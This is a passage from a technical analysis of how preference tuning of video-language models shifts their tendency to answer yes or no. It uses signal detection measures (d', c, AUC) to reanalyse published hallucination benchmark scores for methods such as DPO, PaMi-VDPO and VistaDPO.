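d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the evidence when the target is absent divided by its standard deviation when the target is present. With s = 0.6, d_a stayed constant across the two instructions. A second experiment, with 124 officers, gave s = 0.5.

This matters for any method that reduces a yes-bias. Suppose s is 0.6 for a video model that accepts 87% of true claims and 40% of false ones. If the model only becomes stricter, until it accepts 10% of false claims, it will accept 69% of true ones. Its d' will rise from 1.4 to 1.8, as if its perception had improved. The actual value of s for video models may not be 0.6, since false claims vary in difficulty too, but a modest rise in d' alongside a large change in c is weak evidence of better perception.

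Values of c are comparable only when they come from the same questions. This is because c measures how far a model's cut-off is from the midpoint between its average scores for true and false claims, and that midpoint moves if the false claims get harder. The hypothetical model that always answered yes above a score of 60 has a c of +0.5 on the unlikely events and −0.5 on the expected ones, although it used the same cut-off for both.

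Pooling different kinds of question can also understate a model's ability and hide strong biases. For example, a model might have a d' of 2 on both objects and events, but a c of −1 on objects and +1 on events. Combining equal numbers of both kinds of question gives a d' of 1.3 and a c of 0. Calculating d' and c separately for each kind of question avoids this.

The pair scores in the hypothetical example assumed independent errors. If a model gets 73.7% of each kind of question right, its pair accuracy could be anywhere from 47% to 74%, depending on whether the errors fall in different pairs or the same ones. If it gets 94.9% of one kind and 35.8% of the other right, the range is only 31% to 36%. In Wang and colleagues' results, GPT-4o scored 53.3% on pairs, compared with the 56% expected from independent errors, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO scored 32.0%, compared with an expected 38%. A score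 can fall below the expected value when a model tends to give both questions in a pair the same answer. Because d' and c can't be calculated from a pair score alone, published test results need to include the separate rates.

Rates of 0% and 100% need a correction because z is infinite at both. Hautus (1995) compares two corrections in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*. One replaces a rate of 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of questions, and the other adds 0.5 to each of the four counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Under either correction, a perfect hit rate has a z of about 2.8 on 200 questions but 2.1 on 30, so d' depends partly on the size of the test.

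Corrections also can't recover information that the test didn't collect. In an experiment in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to distinguish word pairs they had produced from pairs they had received. They recognized nearly all of their own, so z(H) stayed near 2.75 and both d' and c varied almost entirely with false alarms. A model that only became stricter would have appeared to discriminate better. The same problem affects MoHallBench's missing outcomes, where most models accepted 99% or 100% of the true claims.

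If replies that are neither yes nor no count as "not yes", both H and F fall and c rises, as if the model had a no-bias. A faulty program for reading replies can instead make a model seem biased toward yes. When Jayakumar and Thilak searched InstructBLIP's text for the first "yes" or "no", the search picked up words that were not the answer, and the model seemed to say yes to everything. The model's internal scores for the two words gave an F1 of 82% to 88% on the same questions. The share of unclear replies should therefore be reported with the other rates.

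### Ranking claims by the model's scores

A yes or no answer leaves out most of the information in the model's scores. The gap log P(yes) − log P(no), where P is the probability the model gives to a word, shows how strongly the model favours yes. Suppose the gaps are 4, 3 and 1 for three true claims and 2, 0.5 and 0.2 for three false ones. All six are above zero, so the model says yes every time and is right half the time. But the true claim has the larger gap in 8 of the 9 possible pairs of a true and a false claim, so the gaps contain useful information about which claims are true that the answers don't show.

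A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves from the highest gap to the lowest. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the share of those comparisons in which the true claim has the larger gap, here 89%, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 50%. Adding the same constant to every gap changes the answers but not the order of the gaps, so a uniform lean towards yes or no doesn't affect the AUC. The AUC doesn't require normal distributions or equal variances, but when both assumptions hold, it equals Φ(d'/√2), so a d' of 1.27 corresponds to an AUC of about 82%.

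When all claims are ranked together, a model can score above 50% without using the clips. For example, it might give "dog" a larger gap than "harpsichord" whatever the clip contains, which raises its score if dogs are also more common among the true claims. Asking the same question about two clips, as VidHalluc does, removes this advantage. Testers can count how often the gap is larger for the clip that makes the claim true, and a model that ignores the clips scores 50%. The University of Birmingham's course notes *Signal Detection Theory* describe similar two-alternative trials, in which a person has to say which of two intervals contained the signal.

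Ra and colleagues report the AUC for versions of their method on audio-visual models. One version adds the scores the model gives with only the input the question is about. The full method first subtracts the scores the model gives with only the question, which removes what the wording alone suggests. On AVHBench, this step raised accuracy from 76.2% to 78.6% and the AUC from 82.7% to 86.1%, averaged over three models, so it improved the ranking as well as the balance of answers. On CMM it made little difference, raising accuracy from 86.8% to 87.0% and the AUC from 93.6% to 94.0%.

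The AUC also depends on using the scores for the spellings of "yes" and "no" that the model produces. On POPE's adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a c of +0.19 under Jayakumar and Thilak's rule that included these spellings and −0.94 under the rule that left them out. Even d' fell, from 1.95 to 1.58, although the model's output was identical. Applying LLaVA-1.5's list of spellings to Qwen2-VL gave an F1 of zero, while a list from Qwen2-VL's own vocabulary gave 85% to 87%.

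A good AUC shows that some cut-off would separate true claims from false ones well, but the answers users get depend on the cut-off the model actually uses. Testers also need the model's probabilities, which the providers of closed models may not offer. Sterchi and colleagues describe an alternative from research on people, which is to ask for a confidence rating instead of a plain yes or no. A scale with k levels gives k − 1 possible cut-offs, enough to draw a rough curve if the ratings reflect the evidence behind the answers.

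## How preference training can change the tendency to say yes

Preference tuning changes the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers. On yes/no questions, it can move the scores for true and false claims further apart, which improves discrimination, or move them all in the same direction, which changes bias. Both can reduce the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

Most of these methods build on direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The usual approach before it was to train a separate reward model on people's preferences, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model's rewards higher. DPO skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of responses. For one pair, the loss is

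loss = −log σ(margin)

margin = β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]

- x is the input, here a question and a clip.
- y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one.
- π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before training.
- β sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. A small β allows larger changes.
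- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Each ratio measures how much training has changed the probability of a response. At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the margin is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls when the preferred response's ratio rises relative to the rejected response's ratio.

### One constant for the readiness to say yes

The following derivation comes from a simple model of a yes/no answer, not from an experiment. Suppose that

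P(yes) = σ(s + b)

where s is the evidence that the clip gives for the claim, and b is a constant that is the same for every question. Raising b produces more yes answers to true and false claims alike and leaves the AUC unchanged.

In a response contrast, the clip is the same and the two responses differ. If the preferred answer is no and only b changes, from b₀ to b, the margin is −β(b − b₀). If the preferred answer is yes, it is +β(b − b₀). The evidence s has cancelled out. Lowering b therefore reduces the loss on every pair that prefers no, whatever the clip shows, and increases it on every pair that prefers yes. If a share q of the pairs prefers no, the loss is lowest at

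b − b₀ = −(1/β) × log [q / (1 − q)]

The shift can be large. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) set β to 0.1 in *mDPO*, a method for image models. At that value, if 60% of pairs prefer no, the loss is lowest when b is about 4 below its starting point, which is enough to lower a 95% probability of yes to 25%. Real training usually stops long before that point and changes much else in the model, but it pushes the model towards no from the first step.

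With equal numbers of yes and no pairs, the DPO loss is lowest at b = b₀, where the model's bias equals the reference model's. Balanced pairs therefore leave an existing yes-bias in place, because the loss depends only on change from the reference model, which has the same bias.

A balanced set of questions can still produce unbalanced preference pairs, because developers often use a model's own wrong answers as the rejected responses. In the invented example at the start, the "before" model accepted 30 of 50 false claims and rejected 2 of 50 true ones. Its errors would yield 32 pairs, and "no" would be the preferred answer in 30 of them. Training on these pairs would reduce the yes-bias, but could create a no-bias if the pairs stayed the same while the model changed.

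Ordinary supervised training on the right answers works differently. Its loss is −log P(right answer), with no reference model. The value of b that minimizes this loss makes the average probability of yes equal the share of questions whose right answer is yes. If the right answers are split evenly between yes and no, training therefore pushes b towards removing a bias.

### From cautious descriptions to more no answers

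Many preference pairs contain descriptions instead of one-word answers. A rejected description might mention a dog that is not in the picture, while the preferred one leaves it out. If most pairs are like this, the preferred response usually claims less, and a model trained on them can learn to name only the things it is surest of. If mentioning a dog and answering "yes" to "Is there a dog?" depend on the same internal confidence, the model would also answer "no" more often.

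Lee's results on four preference-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B fit this account. All four named fewer kinds of object per caption (2.1 to 2.8, compared with 3.2 for the untuned model), though their captions were still 75 to 93 words long. For three of them, Lee also made the untuned model stop earlier, so that it covered the same share of the real objects as the tuned model. Stopping earlier was enough to reproduce 58% to 86% of the improvement in CHAIR, the score for invented objects. Making the three tuned models write longer recovered only 2% to 9% of the coverage they had lost, because nearly all the added mentions repeated objects already in the caption. The tuned models had become less ready to name further objects. On POPE, adding a single constant to the untuned model's scores brought its accuracy to within 0.8 percentage points of theirs.

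This does not prove that caution carried over from descriptions. Lee does not say what in the training caused the change, and some of the training data may have taught short answers directly. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* that the data behind one of the four versions, RLAIF-V, comes partly from VQA-v2, a collection of questions about pictures that includes many yes/no questions. Training on descriptions alone and comparing yes rates before and after would be a cleaner test.

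Preference tuning does not always make descriptions more cautious either. Lee left out a fifth version, POVID, because it did not lower coverage. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with standard DPO, its coverage of real objects on the AMBER test rose from 51.8% to 55.1%.

A single constant b may also be too simple. *Represented but misread* asked models whether an AI had written a text, and the prompt stated what share of the texts were by AI. In models without post-training, changing the stated share shifted the log-odds by nearly the same amount for every text. In most of the post-trained models, the shift differed considerably from text to text. Lee's constant worked well for one image model on simple questions about objects, but a video model may need different values of b for questions about sounds, objects and events.

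### Training that does not need the picture

In the simple model, the clip drops out of the response contrast when only b changes. Wang and colleagues found something similar. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small image model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with standard DPO and once with every image removed. On MMHalBench, a test of free answers that GPT-4 grades, the version trained without images did about as well as the standard one, or slightly better. Standard DPO had itself raised the score only a little, from 2.11 to 2.28 on a scale of zero to six.

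So most of the model's gain came from the wording of the responses. It may have learned, for example, to prefer a certain style, cautious statements or answers that correct the question. The experiment does not show which, and it did not measure the yes rate.

Wang and colleagues' remedy adds a second loss in which only the picture changes. In this media contrast, the response stays the same, and training makes it more likely with the original picture than with a random crop of it. Their method, mDPO, raised Bunny's score to 2.96 and cut its rate of hallucinated answers from 58% to 42%, but its coverage of real objects on AMBER also fell, from 75.6% to 67.4%.

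### Why a media contrast can change the bias too

A loss that depends on the difference between two clips might seem immune to a constant. In the simple model it is not, because b does not cancel. The margin compares the logarithms of two probabilities, and adding the same b changes them by different amounts. For a small change in b,

change in margin = β × [P(yes | altered clip) − P(yes | original clip)] × change in b

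The formula is the same whether the kept answer is yes or no. Suppose the question is "Did you hear a dog bark?", the original clip contains a bark, and the altered clip has a muffled soundtrack. The model's probability of answering yes is 88% for the original and 50% for the altered clip, a ratio of about 1.8. Lowering b by 2 reduces these probabilities to 50% and 12% and raises the ratio to 4.2. The margin widens even though the model is no better at detecting the bark, and it now answers yes to the original clip only half the time.

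| Kept answer | P(yes), original clip | P(yes), altered clip | Change in b that widens the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 88% | 50% | Lower |
| No | 50% | 88% | Higher |
| No | 50% | 12% | Lower |
| Yes or no | 88% | 88% | None |

The second row describes a clip without a bark whose altered version has one. Raising b widens the margin in this case, the reverse of the first row. This requires an alteration that adds evidence for the false claim, but cropping, blurring and muting mostly remove evidence. If the original clip shows a silent dog and the altered one hides the dog, yes becomes less likely, as in the third row. Lowering b then widens the margin, even though the kept answer is no.

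If the kept answers are mostly "yes", or if the alterations only remove things, the model can reduce the loss by answering "no" more often.

The pressure to lower b is weaker than in a response contrast, though. In the example with the bark, with β = 0.1, a drop of 2 in b adds 0.09 to the margin, compared with 0.2 for a response contrast in which "no" is the preferred answer. Lowering b also can't raise the ratio above 7.4, which is e to the power of the difference in evidence. Better perception isn't limited in this way, because it increases the difference in evidence.

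### Video DPO and PaMi-VDPO

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PaMi-VDPO*, apply the media contrast to video. Their basic method, video DPO or VDPO, takes a clip, a question and a correct response from ordinary training data, and makes an altered clip during training. The loss is DPO's, with the same response in both terms:

margin = β × [R(y | original clip) − R(y | altered clip)]

R is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for the response and the reference model's. The data takes little work to produce because nobody has to write or grade rejected responses.

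Ding and colleagues tried six alterations, alone and in combination: cropping the frames, shuffling them, reversing their order, sampling them at a different rate, substituting another clip from the same long video, and substituting a clip from a different video. Clips that differed greatly from the original helped little. The loss fell quickly because a model can tell a kitchen from a football match without checking the details of the response. Clips close to the original helped more but made training unstable.

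The instability comes partly from altered clips that still support the response. Suppose the question is whether there is a cup on the table, and the training example reverses the clip. Yes is still the right answer, but the loss falls if the model makes yes less likely for the reversed clip. Ding and colleagues call such clips false-rejected. In the simple model, they do not push b up or down when the evidence is equal, as the last row of the table shows, but they teach the model to treat an irrelevant difference as if it mattered.

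To check this explanation, Ding and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out 3,000 training questions that depend on the order of events, such as those about direction or sequence. For these questions, shuffling the frames usually makes the original response wrong. Training on them was steadier than training on 3,000 randomly chosen questions with the same shuffling, and it did not harm general performance.

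PaMi-VDPO, the prompt-aware version, avoids sorting the questions in advance. It makes several altered clips for each example and gives more weight to those that change the model's output most:

margin = β × [R(y | original clip) − Σ αᵢ R(y | altered clip i)]

αᵢ = exp(dᵢ) / Σ exp(dⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution for the original clip is from its output distribution for altered clip i. Because the outputs depend on the question, a reversed clip can get a higher weight for a question about order than for a question about a cup. By default the method uses two altered clips. One has shuffled frames, and the other comes from elsewhere in the same video, or is a crop if there is no such clip.

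The weights reduce the problem of false-rejected clips but cannot remove it. The divergence between two distributions is at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. If d compares one pair of distributions, or averages over the words of a response, each of two altered clips therefore has a weight of at least one third, even if it leaves the answer unchanged.

When there are several altered clips, their weights also affect the bias, because the push on b depends on the weighted average of their probabilities of yes, minus the probability for the original. PaMi-VDPO gives most weight to the clips that change the answer most, which also push hardest on b. If the kept answer is yes, that push is towards no. If the kept answer is no, the push depends on whether the alteration happens to create what the question asks about. Shuffling can create the order of events that a question describes, and another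 part of the same video may contain the missing object, but cropping rarely adds anything. The higher pair scores on VideoHallucer that Ding and colleagues report could therefore come partly from a change in bias, as well as from better use of the video.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO trains a model to widen the gap in likelihood between a preferred and a rejected response, and the gap can widen while both become less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can minimize the loss by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the preferred response's probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability.

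Preference training can make the preferred answer less likely. This cannot happen in the simple model, where yes and no share all the probability and any loss for one is a gain for the other, but a real model can produce thousands of other words. Razin and colleagues trained three language models, one prompt at a time, to prefer one word over another in reply to a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1% during training, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Because "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, lowering the probability of "Never" also lowered that of "No", and probability shifted to "Yes", which has the opposite meaning.

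Training on pairs that prefer "No" over "Yes" is less likely to cause this reversal, but it can still shift probability in ways that affect a test. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, mostly because it moved to other spellings such as "yes". A person would read the answer the same way, but a program that checks only the probability of "Yes" would record a sharp drop in yes answers.

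*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-likelihood of whole responses, both preferred and rejected, fell on test data as well as training data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that 99.63% of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first round of training became less likely again in each of the next three. A modified loss, which holds a response's likelihood closer to the reference model's as it drifts away, reduced that share to 4.21%.

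Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACPO* that preference training can cause hallucinations in models that take images as input by making correct descriptions less likely. The preferred and rejected descriptions often share most of their words, including correct names of objects, so penalizing the rejected one also makes those words less likely. The model may then rely more on which words usually appear together in text. Their method weakens the penalty once the gap between the two responses is wide enough, and it generally does better than other preference methods on hallucination tests. This makes their explanation plausible, but the better scores could have other causes, including a change in how readily the model says yes.

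A common remedy is an anchor, an extra term that keeps the preferred response from becoming less likely than it was under the reference model. mDPO uses one, while other methods add ordinary supervised training on the preferred responses. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term and reported little drop in the likelihood of preferred responses, but did not test the same training without the term. In a separate experiment on refusing unsafe requests, Razin and colleagues found that removing pairs with very similar responses worked better than adding supervised training.

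These extra terms also move b. If a model's probability of saying yes is 90% for true claims and 60% for false ones, an anchor on a yes answer pushes b up in proportion to the remaining 10%, while an anchor on a no answer pushes b down in proportion to the 60%. With equal numbers of yes and no anchors, the model says yes less often and loses some of its bias. If the preferred answers are mostly yes, the anchor can push b up, against the effect of the media contrast.

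### Data that should leave the bias alone

In the simple model, a response contrast leaves b unchanged if yes is the preferred answer in half of the pairs and no in the other half. This balance has to hold for the pairs used in training, after developers have discarded questions the model already answers correctly. It should also hold within each kind of question. If the preferred answer is mostly no for sounds and mostly yes for objects, the model can acquire a bias toward no for sounds and toward yes for objects even when the totals are equal.

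A safer design asks every question about two clips with opposite right answers, such as a clip with a bark and the same clip with the bark removed. Training rewards yes over no for the first clip and no over yes for the second, so a constant shift toward either answer helps one preference pair exactly as much as it hurts the other.

The same method works for a media contrast. Training makes "yes" more likely with the bark than without it, and "no" more likely without the bark than with it. Any change in b widens one margin by exactly as much as it narrows the other. The alteration only needs to remove evidence here, because each clip is used once as the original and once as the altered version.

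Two methods for images come close to this design. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, match each picture with a similar one and use each picture's correct response as the other's rejected response. They add a penalty on the squared difference between the two margins. If only b changes, one margin rises and the other falls by the same amount, so the penalty grows with the square of the shift and keeps b near its starting point. But their full loss also contains a standard response contrast and an anchor, which can still move b. For yes/no questions, the pictures must also be matched so that their correct answers differ, since two similar street scenes may both contain a dog.

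Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, edit the picture instead of searching for a similar one. In most of their 19,453 examples, the edit makes a false detail in the rejected response true, for instance by adding the object it names. Cropping and blurring cannot supply this evidence for a false claim. Deng and colleagues keep the edits small so that the model cannot tell the pictures apart by style alone. They show the model both pictures at once, tell it which one to answer from, and train it with each picture in that role.

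Both papers also object to the media contrast on mathematical grounds. The derivation of DPO gives every input a normalizing term, which cancels when two responses share an input. The terms for two different pictures differ and don't cancel, but the usual media contrast omits them. Deng and colleagues describe the result as an uncontrolled offset that varies between training examples. This offset is a separate problem from b, which is a property of the model rather than the loss. Comparing two responses to the same input avoids the offset, and doing so in both directions also balances the pressure on b.

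These symmetric designs leave the bias unchanged, so a model that starts with a strong yes-bias will keep it unless an anchor or supervised training on balanced answers reduces it.

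## What the scores of preference-tuned video models show

When Wang and colleagues introduced VideoHallucer in 2024, they credited DPO with significantly reducing both bias and hallucination. Their evidence was that LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO, a preference-tuned model, got 32.0% of pairs right, while Video-LLaVA, which had similar training data but no DPO, got 17.8%.

The separate scores for basic and hallucinated questions do not support the claim about hallucination. The papers on these models do not report d' or c, so the values here and below are calculated from published averages, assuming that the right answer is yes to every basic question and no to every hallucinated one. A negative c means a lean towards yes.

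| Model | Language model | Basic | Hallucinated | Pairs | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | Vicuna-7B | 95.1% | 20.3% | 17.8% | 0.82 | −1.24 |
| PLLaVA-7B | Vicuna-7B | 75.1% | 55.5% | 38.1% | 0.82 | −0.27 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO-7B | Vicuna-7B | 62.5% | 60.9% | 32.0% | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| PLLaVA-34B | Yi-34B | 90.8% | 50.8% | 45.0% | 1.35 | −0.65 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO-34B | Yi-34B | 73.6% | 51.6% | 32.3% | 0.67 | −0.30 |

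LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO has almost no bias towards yes, but it is no better than Video-LLaVA at separating true claims from false ones, and may be worse. At both sizes, PLLaVA, which had no preference tuning, beat the DPO model built on the same language model. PLLaVA-7B and Video-LLaVA have the same d', so a difference in bias alone can double a pair score.

The fall in d' from 0.82 for Video-LLaVA to 0.60 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO is probably exaggerated, because these values count replies that were neither yes nor no as false alarms. Wang and colleagues' bias measures imply that LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO said yes to about 30% of the false claims and failed to say no to 39%. For Video-LLaVA, the figures are 77% and 80%. If only a clear yes counts as a false alarm, d' is about 0.84 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO and 0.92 for Video-LLaVA, so the two models are nearly equal.

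Neither calculation isolates the effect of DPO, because the two models differ in design and each ran with its own usual number of frames. Wang and colleagues did not test LLaVA-NeXT-Video without DPO, so they lack the comparison needed to support their claim.

### How large a difference has to be

VideoHallucer has 1,000 hallucinated questions and 800 different basic ones, so for a model with typical scores, the standard error is about 0.07 for d' and about 0.035 for c. If two models made their errors independently, the standard errors of the differences would be about 0.10 and 0.05. A difference of less than 0.2 in d' or 0.1 in c could then easily be due to chance.

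A pair score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A comparison between a model and its tuned version is more precise, because both answer the same questions and usually agree. If tuning changes the result for 20% of the pairs, the standard error of the change in score is about 1.4 points. Calculating the exact figure would require the individual answers. Training the same model twice can also give different scores, which these estimates don't account for.

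### Four ways of training LLaVA-OneVision

Ding and colleagues ran a much better controlled comparison to test PaMi-VDPO, their media-contrast method. They trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B in four ways on about 10,000 examples from the same sources: supervised fine-tuning, standard DPO, plain video DPO with one altered clip, and PaMi-VDPO with two altered clips. For standard DPO, they had the model respond to differently altered videos, and GPT-4o chose the preferred and rejected responses.

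They also trained LLaVA-OneVision on LLaVA-Hound, a public set of 17,000 preference examples written by GPT-4V. They then compared DPO with PaMi-VDPO again on another model, LongVA-7B.

| Model and training | Basic | Hallucinated | Pairs | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, untuned | 84.1% | 60.8% | 48.5% | 1.27 | −0.36 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.1% | 61.1% | 50.1% | 1.32 | −0.38 |
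| DPO | 81.9% | 66.2% | 51.2% | 1.33 | −0.25 |
| Plain video DPO | 75.5% | 67.9% | 51.1% | 1.16 | −0.11 |
| PaMi-VDPO | 82.8% | 69.9% | 53.8% | 1.47 | −0.21 |
| DPO on LLaVA-Hound | 82.5% | 63.2% | 50.3% | 1.27 | −0.30 |
| PaMi-VDPO on LLaVA-Hound | 82.4% | 66.5% | 51.6% | 1.36 | −0.25 |
| LongVA, untuned | 83.9% | 58.4% | 46.8% | 1.20 | −0.39 |
| LongVA with DPO | 78.5% | 64.3% | 48.1% | 1.16 | −0.21 |
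| LongVA with PaMi-VDPO | 79.6% | 70.7% | 50.9% | 1.37 | −0.14 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO reached nearly the same d', 1.32 and 1.33. DPO answered "no" more often and scored about one point higher on pairs, a lead too small to trust. On VideoHallucer, Ding and colleagues' results for DPO therefore show a change in bias and no clear gain in discrimination, although they conclude that preference learning works better than supervised fine-tuning.

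Plain video DPO is the clearest case of a pair score rising because of a change in answer bias rather than better discrimination. The score rose by 2.6 points, while average accuracy on single questions fell from 72.5% to 71.7%. The model lost 8.6 points on basic questions and gained 7.1 on hallucinated ones. The change in answer bias (c) is about five standard errors, while the fall in sensitivity (d') could be due to chance. A media contrast alone can produce such a shift in bias.

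PaMi-VDPO did better. If the untuned LLaVA-OneVision had only become stricter, to the same c as the PaMi-VDPO version, it would have accepted about 80% of the true claims and rejected 66% of the false ones. The tuned model accepted 83% and rejected 70%. If errors were independent, the change in c alone would add about two points to the pair score, while Ding and colleagues report a gain of 5.3.

The rise in d', from 1.27 to 1.47, is about two standard errors if the models' errors are independent, and somewhat more if they overlap. But d' assumes equal variances, and with the ratio of 0.6 from Sterchi and colleagues' baggage study, d_a rises by only 0.12 for LLaVA-OneVision and 0.04 for LongVA. No one has measured the ratio for these models, but LongVA's gain could be almost entirely a change in bias.

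Other tests give better evidence that PaMi-VDPO improved perception. On EventHallusion, it raised the share of free descriptions that were correct from 33.2% to 38.5% for LLaVA-OneVision and from 22.2% to 34.8% for LongVA. DPO lowered the share to 31.7% for LLaVA-OneVision and raised it only to 25.9% for LongVA. On three general multiple-choice tests, PaMi-VDPO raised LongVA's average from 58.7% to 60.8%. A greater tendency to answer "no" would not directly improve either kind of score. For LLaVA-OneVision, however, the multiple-choice average was 68.2% with PaMi-VDPO and 68.0% with supervised fine-tuning, a negligible gain.

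It is also unclear which part of PaMi-VDPO helps. With equal weights for the altered clips, the gain on hallucination tests was 4.6 points instead of 5.3, a difference well within sampling error. The choice of clips mattered more, since clips that differed greatly from the original gave a gain of only 0.2 points.

### The same preference data and three starting points

*VistaDPO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents another method of preference tuning for video and compares it with Hound-DPO, which is standard DPO on the LLaVA-Hound data. The comparison uses two models with very different biases.

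| Model and training | Basic | Hallucinated | Pairs | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLLaVA-7B, untuned | 75.1% | 55.5% | 38.1% | 0.82 | −0.27 |
| PLLaVA-7B with Hound-DPO | 69.3% | 58.1% | 36.2% | 0.71 | −0.15 |
| PLLaVA-7B with VistaDPO | 82.5% | 72.1% | 57.8% | 1.52 | −0.17 |
| Video-LLaVA, untuned | 95.1% | 20.3% | 17.8% | 0.82 | −1.24 |
| Video-LLaVA with Hound-DPO | 83.4% | 43.0% | 29.5% | 0.79 | −0.57 |
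| Video-LLaVA with VistaDPO | 98.2% | 64.4% | 54.3% | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

Hound-DPO raised Video-LLaVA's pair score by 11.7 points and lowered PLLaVA's by 1.9. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of data raised LLaVA-OneVision's score by 1.8. After training, all three models answered fewer basic questions correctly and more hallucinated questions correctly. Video-LLaVA gained so much because it started with an extreme bias towards yes, and it was still biased that way after training.

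DPO on LLaVA-OneVision with Ding and colleagues' own data, and on LongVA, had the same effect. In all five comparisons, the model answered "no" more often to both true and false claims. The pair score changed by between −1.9 and +11.7 points, but d' changed by only −0.11 to +0.06, and none of these d' changes is clearly larger than chance. This is the best evidence from VideoHallucer that standard DPO mainly changes video models' answer bias.

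Huang and colleagues probably copied their scores for the untuned PLLaVA and Video-LLaVA from Wang and colleagues instead of running the models again, because the scores match to the decimal. Part of the change between the untuned and tuned scores could therefore come from a different prompt or a different program for reading the replies.

Hound-DPO also raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy on the EventHallusion questions whose right answer is always no, from 30.7% to 35.9% on rare events and from 41.2% to 63.7% on misleading questions. On mixed videos, where the right answer is sometimes yes, its accuracy fell from 57.5% to 15.5%, and PLLaVA's fell from 58.5% to 24.9%. A stronger tendency to say no could explain all of these changes if the right answer to most mixed-video questions is yes. Replies without a clear yes or no could also have lowered the mixed-video scores. Video-LLaVA's overall accuracy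 on EventHallusion's yes/no questions fell from 45.9% to 33.3%, while its VideoHallucer score rose by two thirds.

### VistaDPO's much larger gains

VistaDPO combines several contrasts. One compares a correct response with two wrong ones, one that resembles the video's content and one unrelated to it. Others keep the correct response but replace the whole video with an unrelated one, the relevant segment with an irrelevant one, or a key frame with a version that masks the important object. Another term works on individual words.

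For PLLaVA, d' rose from 0.82 to 1.52, an increase of about seven standard errors. The tuned model did better on both basic and hallucinated questions, so a change in bias cannot explain the result, and unequal variances would make little difference. It also improved on all three parts of EventHallusion's yes/no test.

Better discrimination on VideoHallucer may not mean better perception in general, though. Huang and colleagues trained the model on 7,200 questions built from 14 existing video collections, and annotators marked the relevant times, frames and objects. The questions cover objects, relations, actions and sequences, much like those in VideoHallucer. The model may have learned to use the video better, but it may also have learned to handle this style of question or to recognize typical false alternatives.

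Video-LLaVA's scores with VistaDPO cannot all be right. The model fails 1.8% of the basic questions and 35.6% of the hallucinated ones, so it can fail at most 37.4% of the pairs and must get at least 62.6% right, but the published score is 54.3%. The six partial versions of the method that Huang and colleagues tested on Video-LLaVA have the same inconsistency, each by about seven points or more. A single misprint is unlikely, since the percentage gains in the paper match the printed scores. The basic, hallucinated and pair scores may come from different sets of questions or different ways of averaging. Until someone resolves this, the high d' of 2.5 that these figures give would mean little.

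*No Place to Hide* (Huang et al., 2026), which introduced Vidpair-Halluc, cites Hound-DPO, PaMi-VDPO and VistaDPO as evidence that visual preference pairs can make a model's answers depend more closely on the video. The published scores support this for VistaDPO on PLLaVA and, more weakly, for PaMi-VDPO, but not for Hound-DPO, whose training pairs contrast responses rather than videos.

### Gains reported only as pair scores

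Some papers don't report the two rates needed to separate bias from discrimination. Sarkar and Etemad (2025), in *Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization*, present RRPO, which penalizes only the wrong phrases in a rejected response and keeps the model close to its starting point. The model itself generates the rejected responses from masked or shuffled videos. For VideoHallucer, the main results include only pair scores.

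| Model | Untuned | With DPO | With RRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat2 | 23.1% | 22.1% | 32.9% |
| LLaVA-Video | 50.0% | 53.3% | 55.7% |
| LongVU | 39.2% | 40.9% | 44.0% |

The gains with RRPO, between 4.8 and 9.8 points, are probably too large to be due to the choice of questions alone. But the scores don't show whether the models perceived more, answered "no" more often or gave clearer replies. VideoChat2 is the most doubtful case. Wang and colleagues measured its pair score at 7.8%, with many unclear replies. Sarkar and Etemad got 23.1% from the untuned model, a difference of 15 points, which is larger than the gain from training. They attribute such differences to frame counts, prompts, the version of GPT used for grading and occasional implementation problems.

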